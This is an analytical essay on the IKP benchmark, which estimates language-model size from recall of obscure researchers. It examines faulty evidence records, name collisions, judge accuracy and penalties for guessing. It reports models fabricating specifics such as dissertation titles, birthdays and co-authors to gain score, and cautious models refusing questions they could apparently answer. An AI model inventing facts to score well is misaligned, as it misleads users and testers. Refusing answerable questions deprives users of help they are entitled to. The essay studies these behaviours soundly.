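A label assigned this way describes where someone publishes, which may differ from how they or others would describe their work. Dan Schatzberg's label is computer architecture, but EbbRT is a framework for building operating systems, so a model that has learned about it might reasonably answer "operating systems". The judge should accept this if it is one of the record's secondary subfields. If it isn't, the paper's main text and appendix disagree on the grade. The main text gives half credit for a correct artifact with a closely related subfield, while the appendix treats any unlisted subfield as wrong.

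Li then filled in the rest of the record, mostly from the researcher's OpenAlex profile:

| Field | What the record holds | True facts it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary subfields | Up to three | Further areas of someone who works widely |
| Institutions | The one or two most recent | Earlier employers and universities |
| Systems | Short capitalised words in the titles of the ten most-cited papers | Systems whose names aren't in those titles |
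| Venues | Five or six | Places where the person publishes less often |
| Co-authors | The five with the most joint papers | All other co-authors |
| Works | The five most-cited papers | Recent and little-cited papers |

Suppose a model answers that Schatzberg works on computer architecture and helped build EbbRT. The judge compares the subfield with the main label, its synonyms and the secondary labels, then looks for EbbRT in the record. It finds both, so the answer earns full credit.

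### True artifacts that are missing from the record

Li's rubric treats specifics that are "absent from the evidence bundle" as a sign of fabrication. That would be reasonable if the record were complete, but it holds only five co-authors and five papers. The networking researcher Mario Gerla, for example, has about 54,000 citations in OpenAlex and has written papers with far more than five people. If a model names a real co-author who isn't among the five, the judge can't distinguish that name from an invented one.

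This probably happens less often than one would expect from the size of the record, because a model is most likely to have learned a researcher's best-known papers and closest collaborators, and the record contains those.

The risk is greater when a model has learned about someone from a source other than papers. In Li's audit of 20 researchers, 54% of models recognised Lysecky, a systems researcher with only 382 citations. Li attributes cases like this to widely used artifacts, including the zyBooks online textbooks and a free programming course on YouTube. A model that learned about Lysecky through zyBooks might well name it in its answer. But a search for capitalised words in paper titles could easily miss that name, and the answer would then match only if OpenAlex listed zyBooks as an employer.

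Institutions can also disappear from the record. If Schatzberg changed jobs twice, a new record might list only the two latest employers and leave out Boston University and Meta. A model trained before the moves could only know the older employers, so its answer wouldn't match the record. Storing every past institution would prevent this error, but it would also give a model that guesses more chances to match.

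A second search could catch many of the other errors. When an answer gives the right subfield but names an artifact that isn't in the short record, a program could search the researcher's full list of publications for it before the judge calls it a fabrication.

### Records that mix two people

OpenAlex sometimes puts the work of two people with the same name into one author profile. Li audited 20 researchers and found this problem with Yan Jiao and Xinming Wang, who appeared to be systems researchers with about 46,000 and 45,000 citations. The citations belonged to people with the same names in other fields, and Li mentions chemistry, atmospheric science and medicine.

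Suppose the other Yan Jiao is a chemist, and the computer scientist's record wrongly includes the chemist's university. A model might guess the subfield correctly and add that university because the chemist appears more often in its training data. The judge would find a match and give full credit for an artifact that is false for the computer scientist.

A mixed record can also make a correct answer look wrong. If the chemist's papers fill all five places for works, a real paper by the computer scientist will not match. Only 6% of models recognised Yan Jiao and 1% recognised Xinming Wang. Most models may not know these researchers, but faulty records could also have lowered these figures. Li checked some records with shared names by hand and may have corrected these two.

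In sixteen cases, all in T7, Li found no computer scientist behind the name. The OpenAlex profiles belonged to a chemist, a virologist, a radiologist and others outside the field. T7 has 100 researcher questions, so about one in six had no valid answer. Li replaced these people with computer scientists in the same subfields, confirmed on the web that the replacements existed, and checked that none of the landmark models could answer the new questions.

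Such errors would collect in T7, the hardest tier, because the landmark models will usually fail if the person doesn't exist or the record describes someone else. Li saw the same effect in the Wikidata questions. After the stored answers to five T7 questions were corrected, all five moved down to T5, because the judge had marked correct answers wrong.

### How many researchers share a name

Even a perfect record doesn't help if the question could refer to two computer scientists. Li's original filter removed two-character Chinese names and names with only an initial for the given name if several researchers shared them. The outside auditors of the paper's first version searched OpenAlex and found that many shared names remained, flagging 86 of the 345 researcher questions (24.9%). Li later ran a similar search and flagged 59 (17.1%).

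The auditors flagged a name if OpenAlex showed at least two researchers with that name and at least 50 citations each. Li flagged a question if another researcher had exactly the same name, a different institution and at least 100 citations. The institution condition is useful because a database can split one person's papers between two profiles, which then look like two people.

Li's rule is usually stricter about what counts as a collision, but not always. These invented cases show how the two rules differ if one applies them literally:

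| Citations of the person in the question | Person with the same name | Auditors' rule | Li's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 citations, different institution | Flagged | Not flagged |
| 200 | 5,000 citations, same institution | Flagged | Not flagged |
| 200 | 5,000 citations, different institution | Flagged | Flagged |
| 20 | 5,000 citations, different institution | Not flagged | Flagged |

The case in the last row matters most for the hard tiers. A model is likely to confuse a researcher who has 20 citations with a famous person of the same name, but the auditors' rule misses this case because only one of the two has 50 citations.

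Both figures only approximate the number of ambiguous questions. As described, neither rule considers the other person's field, so both could flag a computer scientist who shares a name with a much-cited surgeon, even though the question specifies computer science. Both rules also depend on OpenAlex having a separate profile for each person. If it has merged two people into one profile, as in the mixed records described above, a search may find only one person, and the automated audits could miss the problem.

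Li removed the 59 flagged researcher questions, 29 ambiguous Wikidata questions and one question with a wrong answer. The fitted line's R², the share of the variation in models' accuracy that their size explains, then rose from 0.900 to 0.910. The 90% prediction interval narrowed from a factor of 3.45 in either direction to 3.20, and the size estimates for leading closed models changed by less than 5%.

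Li reasonably concludes that the ambiguous questions had added noise, but the small change doesn't show that the remaining records are accurate. If no model can get credit for a question, every model loses the same point, so the fitted line moves down but the models stay just as close to it. A test could have a high R² and still contain many broken questions.

### Ways to identify the right person

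Naming the field in the question, as IKP does, is the simplest fix, but it doesn't distinguish two computer scientists named Wei Zhang or correct a computer scientist's record that wrongly includes a chemist's papers.

Unique identifiers help a tester build the record. DBLP assigns them to authors, and Li checked combinations of name and institution against them. A tester could also check whether a researcher's most-cited papers in OpenAlex appear under the same person's DBLP identifier. If they don't, the OpenAlex profile may belong partly or wholly to someone else. This check would probably have flagged the sixteen T7 names, since DBLP is unlikely to list a radiologist's medical papers. However, the question gives the model only the name, so an identifier in the record can't make an ambiguous question clear.

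A question needs another detail when the name in it could refer to more than one thing. Li added such details to the Wikidata questions after finding some that asked only when "Putnam" was founded, which could mean a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Each detail, such as a year, country or publisher, comes from a different Wikidata field than the answer. About 65% of the T7 candidates remained suitable after this change.

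A suitable detail is harder to find for a researcher, because many useful details are themselves acceptable artifacts. "Wei Zhang of Tsinghua University" identifies the person better, but a model could repeat "Tsinghua University" and earn credit for it, so the tester would have to stop accepting that institution. A paper title would usually reveal the subfield as well. The year of someone's first paper reveals less, but it won't help if the model hasn't learned it.

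A tester could instead accept an answer about any computer scientist with that name, as long as the subfield and the artifact belong to the same person. This would avoid penalizing a model for a correct answer about the other Wei Zhang. It would also make guessing easier, because each additional person adds more acceptable combinations of subfield and artifact.

Dropping shared names avoids these problems but changes who is in the test. In Li's data, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names, compared with 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names, after controlling for citations. Ambiguous questions and records may explain part of this gap. But a test that drops common names will mostly measure knowledge of people with distinctive names, and may overestimate how well models know researchers in general.

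### Which facts are easiest to verify

Even when a record describes the right person or place, its facts may be wrong. Li compared Wikidata's answers for obscure entities with Wikipedia and other web sources, and found large differences between types of fact:

| Type of fact | Answers confirmed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Body of water a river flows into | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | About 95% | Li's code took the wrong date |
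| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
| Film director | 67–100% | Several films with the same title |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation listed instead of a person |
| Sculptor | About 70% | The foundry listed instead of the artist |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the original story listed |
| Headquarters | 25% | An old location |

These percentages are rough because Li made only about 120 web checks in total. Some of the errors were in Wikidata itself. It had Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos years after its 2019 move to San Jose, and it credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it. Another error came from Li's code. Wikidata had the correct founding year for the George Eastman Museum, 1947, but the code had taken 1905, the year its building was constructed.

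River mouths are easy to verify because they rarely change and there is usually only one correct answer. Headquarters are harder because they move, and databases may list the old location for years. Li doesn't report a similar comparison for the facts in the researcher records, but the same reasoning should apply. Once two people have published a paper together, its title and their co-authorship don't change, but their employers can. Institutions are therefore the artifacts most likely to go out of date, and they are also relatively easy to guess.

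### How accurately the judge compares answers

Li estimates from a manual audit that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, makes a mistake on 0.1–0.2% of answers. The paper evaluates 201 models on 1,400 questions, so roughly 280 to 560 of the 281,400 verdicts would be wrong. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts Li checked or how many of them concerned researchers.

Such a low error rate is plausible for a question about the capital of Norway, where the judge only has to recognise "Oslo". Questions about researchers require more interpretation. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Zhongzhi Luan's field as high-performance computing and also mentioned "related areas in computer architecture". The recorded label is computer architecture, and the judge marked the answer correct, though a stricter judge might not have.

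Researcher questions make up about a quarter of the test. Even if every mistake occurred on those questions, the judge's error rate on them would be only 0.4–0.8%, provided Li's audit sample was representative. However, this rate covers only the judge's own mistakes. If a record describes the wrong person, the score is wrong even when the judge compares the answer with the record perfectly.

Other tests of language-model judges report much higher error rates. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found a judge about 92% accurate on short factual answers and 94% accurate on long ones. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents over long tasks, the judge's verdicts matched human labels for 92.67% of 300 answers.

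Human graders disagree too. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers graded 235 answers by the same criteria as a GPT-4o judge. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of the answers, while the judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. If people can disagree on about one answer in 23, an error rate of one in 500 or 1,000 is meaningful only for answers that leave very little room for interpretation.

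None of these tests used Li's judge or questions, and some of the judges are now old, so their error rates don't transfer directly to IKP. The results still suggest that a tester should measure the judge's accuracy separately for researcher answers.

The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human verdicts. They agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that humans had accepted, often because an answer was true but not specific enough, and accepted 0.9% that humans had rejected. It therefore rejected 15% of the answers humans had accepted and accepted about 3% of those they had rejected.

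Suppose a judge with these error rates graded a model that never refuses. If the model knew half the answers, it would score about 44%, which is 6 points too low, mainly because the judge rejects some right answers. If it knew only 2%, it would score nearly 5%, and most of its credit would come from wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the hardest tiers, even a small tendency to accept wrong answers can therefore affect the score more than a strong tendency to reject right ones.

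A reference such as the evidence record helps the judge reject wrong answers, but it also introduces errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on a reference miss whatever it leaves out. Averaging several judges' verdicts doesn't remove an error they all share. If Gerla's record omits a co-author, three judges will probably miss that co-author just as one would.

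*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, graded too generously in a small test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 had the policy text that the chatbot had retrieved and graded correctness from 0 to 2. Its average grade was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from human graders, and its agreement with them was only slight. Newer models don't necessarily grade more accurately when the task leaves room for interpretation.

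The judge also has to recognise refusals. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge and a human disagreed in 16 of 100 cases about whether the model had declined to answer. In ten of these, the judge labelled the answer a refusal and the human didn't. The same disagreement could easily occur in IKP, because Li's rubric counts an answer that "expresses uncertainty" as a refusal. If a model says "I'm not certain, but I think Schatzberg worked on EbbRT", its answer contains a matching artifact and also fits the rubric's description of a refusal.

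Some refusals in Li's results may have been failed requests. The outside auditors found that the code turned failed requests into empty answers, which the judge classified as refusals. When one auditor ran out of credit with the service that provided the models, GPT-4o-mini appeared to refuse every question from T4 onwards.

A tester can catch many of these errors without a better judge. The code should mark failed requests as missing and repeat them. The judge could also quote the artifact from the answer and the matching item from the record, so that a simple program can confirm that each quotation appears in its source. People would still need to review a sample of the verdicts on researchers. That sample should include rejected answers, and reviewers should look up unmatched artifacts outside the record, because otherwise they would repeat its omissions.

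## How right, partial, refused and invented answers are scored

The judge compares each answer with the evidence record and gives it one of four verdicts, each with a fixed score. These scores determine whether a model scores better by guessing than by refusing. Li asks for an artifact but gives half a point for a correct subfield without one, so a model that guesses subfields will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that refuses.

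| Verdict | What the answer contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | An accepted subfield and at least one item that matches the record | 1 |
| Half credit | An accepted subfield but no artifact | 0.5 |
| Refusal | A statement that the model doesn't know | 0 |
| Wrong | An unlisted subfield, or a confidently stated artifact that isn't in the record | λ |

Here λ is the wrong-answer penalty, which is zero or negative. Questions about anything other than researchers have no half credit.

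Li's descriptions of these rules don't fully agree. The revised results use λ = 0, which makes a wrong answer worth the same as a refusal, but the appendix still sets λ to −1, as in the first version of the paper. In one passage of the main text, the judge accepts an answer only if it includes a matching artifact, but the scoring table gives 0.5 to a label with no artifact.

### What a guessed label is worth

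If a model names only a subfield, and is right with probability p, its expected score is

0.5p + λ(1 − p)

The best single guess, "computer security", is right 18% of the time. With no penalty, it scores an average of 0.09 points per question, compared with zero for refusing. At λ = −1, it loses an average of 0.73 points. Guessing then scores better than refusing only if 0.5p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability that the guess is right, so the model has to be more than two-thirds sure of the subfield.

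| Credit for a right label alone | Average score of an 18% guess at λ = 0 | Average score at λ = −1 | Confidence above which guessing pays at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (label-only grading) | +0.18 | −0.64 | 50% |
| 0.5 (IKP) | +0.09 | −0.73 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.82 | Never pays |

IKP's questions don't mention the scores, so models can't adjust to them during the test, but the scores still favour some answering habits over others. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and know nothing about the 259 researchers in the three hardest tiers. One always refuses, and the other always guesses a subfield with an 18% chance of success. With no penalty, the guesser's seven-tier average is 1.7 points higher than the refuser's, which makes it look about 1.3 times as large on Li's fitted line. At λ = −1, its average is 13.5 points lower (if negative tier scores stay negative). A penalty of about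 0.11 would give both models the same score, because the guesser's gains and losses would cancel out.

Half credit is meant to reward partial knowledge, but whether it mostly does so depends on how obscure the researchers are. If a model knows only the subfield for 5 researchers out of 100 and guesses for the other 95, it earns 2.5 points from knowledge and about 8.6 from luck. If it knows the subfield for 50 and guesses for the rest, it earns 25 points from knowledge and 4.5 from luck. Giving no credit for a bare label therefore seems worthwhile in the hardest tiers but not in the easier ones. A tester who adopts this strict rule could still report the share of bare labels separately.

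Under the strict rule, a model could still guess both parts of the answer. At the illustrative 0.5% guess rate from earlier, this would earn 0.005 points per question with no penalty, compared with 0.09 for guessing a bare label in IKP.

The rubric also has to cover a right subfield with an invented artifact. Li's appendix counts this answer as wrong. Elsewhere, Li describes a wrong answer as a mismatched subfield together with fabricated details, which suggests that a right subfield might keep its half point. The choice affects whether it pays to invent something:

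- If an invented artifact makes the whole answer wrong, a model that is certain of the subfield risks a safe half point by adding one. It should do so only if it is more than 50% sure of the artifact at λ = 0, or more than 75% sure at λ = −1.
- If the answer keeps its half point, adding an invented artifact costs nothing and will occasionally earn full credit.

The first rule is better at discouraging fabrication. But at λ = −1, a model that is 60% sure of a co-author will do better by leaving the name out. The rule also penalises a true artifact if the record omits it.

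### Exam penalties and confidence thresholds

Exam boards also have to deal with guessing. The traditional correction on a multiple-choice question with k options deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer and nothing for a blank. With five options, a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of gaining a point and a four-in-five chance of losing a quarter of a point, so on average it gains nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers.

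The penalty of 0.11 above is the same correction, adapted to a half-point reward and an 18% chance of success. In general, a blind guess has an expected score of zero when the penalty equals the credit for a right answer multiplied by g/(1 − g), where g is the chance that the guess is right. For a founding year with 500 equally likely options, that penalty is 0.002. No single λ can therefore bring the expected score of a blind guess to zero on all of IKP's questions.

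The correction also works only for blind guesses. A student who can rule out two of the five options has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains a sixth of a point on average by guessing. A model that vaguely associates a name with networking would also gain by answering.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models do not correct for guessing, and that this is one reason models keep making things up. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, a model can never raise its expected score by refusing. A model that always guesses will score higher on such a test than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it doesn't know the answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer the model that guesses. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

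Training, where right-or-wrong scoring is also common, provides some support for this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that models trained to maximise such a score often give more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. In their alternative, the model also states its confidence, and the reward includes a Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For a guess that is right 18% of the time, claiming 90% confidence gives an average squared error of 0.67, while stating 18% gives 0.15. Damani and colleagues found that this training improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy. The result shows that rewards can change how models handle uncertainty, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers chasing test scores.

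Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3), and 90% to 9 points.

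IKP ends its prompt by instructing the model to say so if it doesn't know who the person is, but doesn't specify how sure the model must be before answering. A model that is 30% sure could reasonably answer or say it doesn't know, so its score depends partly on its knowledge and partly on its caution. Stating a confidence threshold, t, would give every model the same standard for when to answer. If a correct bare label earns half a point, the matching penalty for a wrong one would be 0.5 × t/(1 − t).

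The proposal works only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, give reason to doubt that it does. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after initial training, but less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers.

### How often current models guess

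Some newer tests of factual recall penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, uses a score that amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that refuses every question scores 0, and one that gets every question wrong scores −100.

Most models guessed a lot when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025. All but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them, and the next lowest attempted 65%.

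A year later, the leading models do better, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. The October 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, include a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and refused answers. The lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%.

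| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

The penalty determines which of these models comes first. Fable leads by about 9 points with no penalty, but Carbon leads by 8 when the penalty is one point, and they would tie at roughly half a point. If the same thing happened in IKP, where Li converts scores into model sizes, the penalty would also determine which model looked larger.

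Accuracy rankings alone don't show how often a model guesses, because a model can reach high accuracy whether it refuses or guesses when it doesn't know the answer. So although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), we can't tell from that ranking how often it guessed.

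Claude Fable 5.1's rate of about 69% is hard to reconcile with Li's description of the balance between wrong answers and refusals as a stable "vendor signature". In IKP's three hardest tiers, Claude models ranged from 3% to 28% on the same measure. OpenAI's models varied even more, from 3–4% for the small GPT-5 versions to almost 100% for GPT-4.1. The two tests use different questions and settings, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume that a new model will guess as often as its predecessor, or that knowing which company made it is enough to correct for guessing.

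### Rounding negative scores up to zero

With a penalty, a model can score below zero on a tier. The code for the first version of IKP rounded these scores up to zero, which had a large effect on the size estimates. Li's revised analysis at λ = −1 estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion parameters with the rounding and 1.5 trillion without it.

The rounding mainly helps small models that guess. If a small model gets 2% of the T7 questions right and 95% wrong, its score on that tier at λ = −1 is −93%, and rounding this up to zero raises its seven-tier average by 13 points. Rounding doesn't help a large model on a tier where its score is positive, so every wrong answer there lowers its average.

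Raising the small models' scores makes the fitted line flatter, so the same difference in accuracy corresponds to a larger difference in size. At λ = −1, a tenfold increase in size adds 29.5 points without rounding and 16.5 points with it. A model that scores 15 points more than another would therefore look about 3 times as large without rounding and about 8 times as large with it.

| λ | Negative tier scores | R² | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
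|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None possible | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion | 7.3 trillion |
| −0.25 | Rounded up to zero | 0.936 | 4.1 trillion | 9.4 trillion |
| −0.25 | Kept | 0.931 | 3.0 trillion | 6.2 trillion |
| −1 | Rounded up to zero | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion | 18.0 trillion |
| −1 | Kept | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion | 4.8 trillion |
| −2 | Rounded up to zero | 0.920 | 4.4 trillion | 34.5 trillion |
| −2 | Kept | 0.723 | 1.0 trillion | 4.1 trillion |

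A model can't know less than nothing, so a score of −93% isn't a sensible measure of knowledge. Rounding negative scores up to zero avoids this, and the rounded scores fit the known model sizes better. But rounding also hides real differences. A model with 40% right and 60% wrong gets the same zero as one with 2% right and 95% wrong, although it may know far more. Nor does the better fit make the estimates for closed models more reliable. At λ = −2, the rounded scores have an R² of 0.920 and put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 34.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times the estimate without rounding. Gemini 3.1 Pro's role as a landmark inflates its score, but the difference between the two estimates comes from the rounding.

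In the reply to the outside audit, Li accepted that the results were this sensitive. With the first version's data, turning off the rounding alone reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion. Li listed ten combinations of penalty, rounding and reference models, with estimates from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion. Li had chosen the settings by looking for the highest R² on open models, and conceded that the paper should have given a range instead of a single number.

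### The case for no penalty

Setting λ to zero ends the dispute, because no tier score can then be negative. Li also argues that a test with fewer adjustable settings is more trustworthy, since nobody can tune it to get the estimate they want. This is a good argument here, because the test's first results depended heavily on its settings. The half point for a bare label is still a setting, though, and a tester could just as well have picked 0 or 0.25.

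Li also argues that a penalty doesn't materially improve the fit, but the paper's figures make this debatable. A mild penalty of 0.25 raises R² from 0.910 to 0.936 with rounding and to 0.931 without it. With rounding, the the share of variation that model size leaves unexplained falls by more than a quarter, from 9.0% to 6.4%, and the 90% prediction interval narrows from a factor of 3.20 in either direction to 2.64. This is a bigger improvement than Li got from removing the 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. A penalty of 0.25 is also much closer than a full point to the 0.11 that would cancel out blind subfield guesses. The improvement could have many causes, but it suggests that a full point was too harsh.

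The size estimates still depend on the penalty. Raising it from zero to a full point lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, from about 2.2 trillion parameters to about 1.2 trillion. It raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses often, from about 538 billion to about 1.2 trillion. GPT-4.1 therefore looks about four times as large as Opus 4.7 with no penalty, but about the same size with a full-point penalty.

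### Models that know but refuse

The main drawback of not penalizing wrong answers is that the score underestimates what a cautious model can recall. Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the T5 questions and scored 51.1% overall, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15% and scored 72.6%. On the fitted line, that gap in scores would make Sonnet 4 about one-twentieth the size of 3.7 Sonnet. Li considers it more likely that Sonnet 4 refused questions it could have answered correctly.

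The two scores aren't enough to settle this, because Sonnet 4 may also have learned fewer obscure facts. Two modes of the same model make a better comparison. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned step by step before answering, its score fell by 11 points, which Li attributes largely to more refusals. Reasoning wouldn't have removed facts from the model's weights, but estimating its size from the lower score gives a figure about one-fifth as large.

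The same problem probably explains why the size estimate with no penalty falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li notes that the later models refuse far more often and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

A penalty changes how cautious models compare with reckless ones, but it can't show what a cautious model knows. If a model refuses a question, it scores zero whether or not it could have answered. A tester could ask the refused questions again and request the model's best guess. With a label-only question, the results would be hard to interpret, because a model with no knowledge could get 18% right. Matching artifacts would be much better evidence of knowledge, because they are hard to guess.

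Suppose Sonnet 4 refused to answer about 85 of 100 researchers, then gave full-credit answers for 40 of those 85 when asked to guess. Luck could hardly explain this, so the model would have refused questions it knew the answers to. If it gave full-credit answers for only one or two, it probably didn't know the rest well enough to name anything specific. Asking for an artifact is therefore useful even for models that rarely guess, as long as the tester finds a way to make them answer.

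### Whether asking for an artifact leads to invented ones

A model that guesses only a subfield gives one wrong label at worst. If the question also requires a paper or co-author, the same model may also invent a title or name someone the researcher has never worked with. This requirement could also make the model more likely to guess.

The final sentence of IKP's question is meant to offset this, but it covers only a model that can't identify the person. It gives no instruction for a model that can name the person's field but none of their work. Such a model can give only the field, refuse to answer, or invent an artifact. Li doesn't report results with and without the artifact request, or with and without the final sentence, so the effect of each is unknown.

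Models do invent details of this kind. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave specific titles on plausible topics, such as boosting and online algorithms or learning in games, but none got the title or the year right. In IKP, an answer like this might well get the subfield right and the artifact wrong.

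Permission to refuse doesn't always help. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only "If you know". It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is one question to one model, but IKP has similar results on a larger scale. GPT-4.1 almost never refused in the three hardest tiers, even though the researcher questions there invite it to, while Claude models usually refused. The invitation may affect some models a lot and others not at all.

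There is also a theoretical reason to expect more invention about obscure people. Kalai and colleagues show that after initial training alone, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Papers by a researcher with 20 citations are likely to be similarly rare in the data. The result assumes that the model's probabilities closely match its training data, so it doesn't apply to a model that later training has taught to refuse, which fits the wide differences between models in IKP.

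There is little recent evidence on invented references, and some of it measures something slightly different. Kodali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas*, asked GPT-4 to produce complete reference records from titles, web addresses and identifiers. With an ordinary prompt, 6 of 13 records matched those in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, compared with 10 of 12 when a stricter prompt told the model to check academic databases and allowed it to answer "Couldn't verify".

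The improvement is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence about the effect of permission to refuse. The stricter prompt changed several things at once, and with so few records, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Many mismatches also involved details such as page ranges or the form of an author's name, so a record could fail even if the paper was real. The measure is also doubtful because a program that took its records directly from Crossref matched Crossref in 0 of 18 cases.

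A tester could measure both effects by asking about the same researchers in four ways: with and without the artifact request, each with and without permission to refuse. If asking for an artifact leads models to invent answers, they should refuse less often when the question includes that request. The tester could also try a version that gives permission to leave out each part separately, such as "Name the subfield if you know it, and add a paper, system, institution or co-author only if you are confident that it is right." A model that can recall only the subfield could then answer without inventing the rest, and the tester would have more reason to treat an unmatched artifact as an avoidable mistake.

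## Asking for any specific fact, and testing with invented people

If a question asks for a paper, system, institution or co-author, a model that knows something else about the person can fail. NameRank, a test that Li and Noah Shi of the University of Washington presented in July 2026 in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, avoids this by asking what a model knows about a person or thing. It gives credit for any true, specific fact that the model couldn't have guessed or copied from the question.

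The question begins with "Tell me what you know about", then gives the name and a short description of the person's role, employer and field. The instructions are to reply "unknown" if the model doesn't recognise the name, and to keep the answer to about 150 words.

The description identifies the person and also ensures that the easiest guesses get no credit. Answers receive either full credit or none. If the description presented Dan Schatzberg as a computer architecture researcher at Meta, a model would get no credit for repeating his field or employer, but it would get full credit for naming EbbRT.

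A broad question is also fairer to models that have learned different things about the same person. About 86% of the models recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but only 5% of the answers about him mentioned nanoGPT, a small program he created. If the judge had accepted only nanoGPT, nearly all of these answers would have failed.

### What the judge may credit

The judge is Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which also grades IKP. It receives the name, the description, the model's answer and a reference text of 100 to 200 words about the person, and returns yes or no. Li's IKP rubric bases the verdict on the evidence record, but NameRank also lets the judge use its own knowledge. The judge may reject a claim based on any of its own knowledge, but may credit one only if the reference text or its own reliable knowledge confirms it.

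This difference matters when the person is obscure. If a model invents a paper title for a little-known researcher, the judge will usually know nothing that contradicts it. A judge that credited everything it couldn't refute would reward invention most for the people it knew least about. Li and Shi tightened the rule further for competition medallists, fellowship holders and people who have written minor papers. For them, the judge credits only major, well-documented achievements and facts in the reference text.

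Letting the judge use its own knowledge partly solves the problem of short records. If a model names a real co-author of Mario Gerla who is missing from the record, a judge that has learned about the collaboration can still credit the answer. But this helps most with famous people. A model that has learned an obscure fact gets no credit if the fact is missing from both the reference text and the judge's knowledge.

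A judge's memory is also a weak substitute for a document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three judges to find unsupported claims, with and without the source texts. Their measure averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so random guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the sources and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can tell what a document supports without reading it, but the judges' general knowledge made up for very little of the missing information.

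Another problem with NameRank is that one of the models it tests is a version of Gemini 3 Flash. If that model has learned something false about someone, the judge may have the same error and confirm the answer.

The scoring also doesn't penalize guessing, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. As in IKP, a longer answer has more chances to include a lucky match. The judge should reject a biography of the wrong person, but an answer with one true detail and several invented ones appears to get full credit.

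### Results and checks

Li and Shi tested 36 models on 4,685 entities in 54 groups, including academics, athletes, writers, software projects and research papers. An entity's score is the share of models that recognised it, so 0.12 means about four of the 36 did. Little-known researchers averaged 0.40, computer science faculty 0.55, open-source software projects 0.87 and named machine-learning methods 0.92. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged only 0.12.

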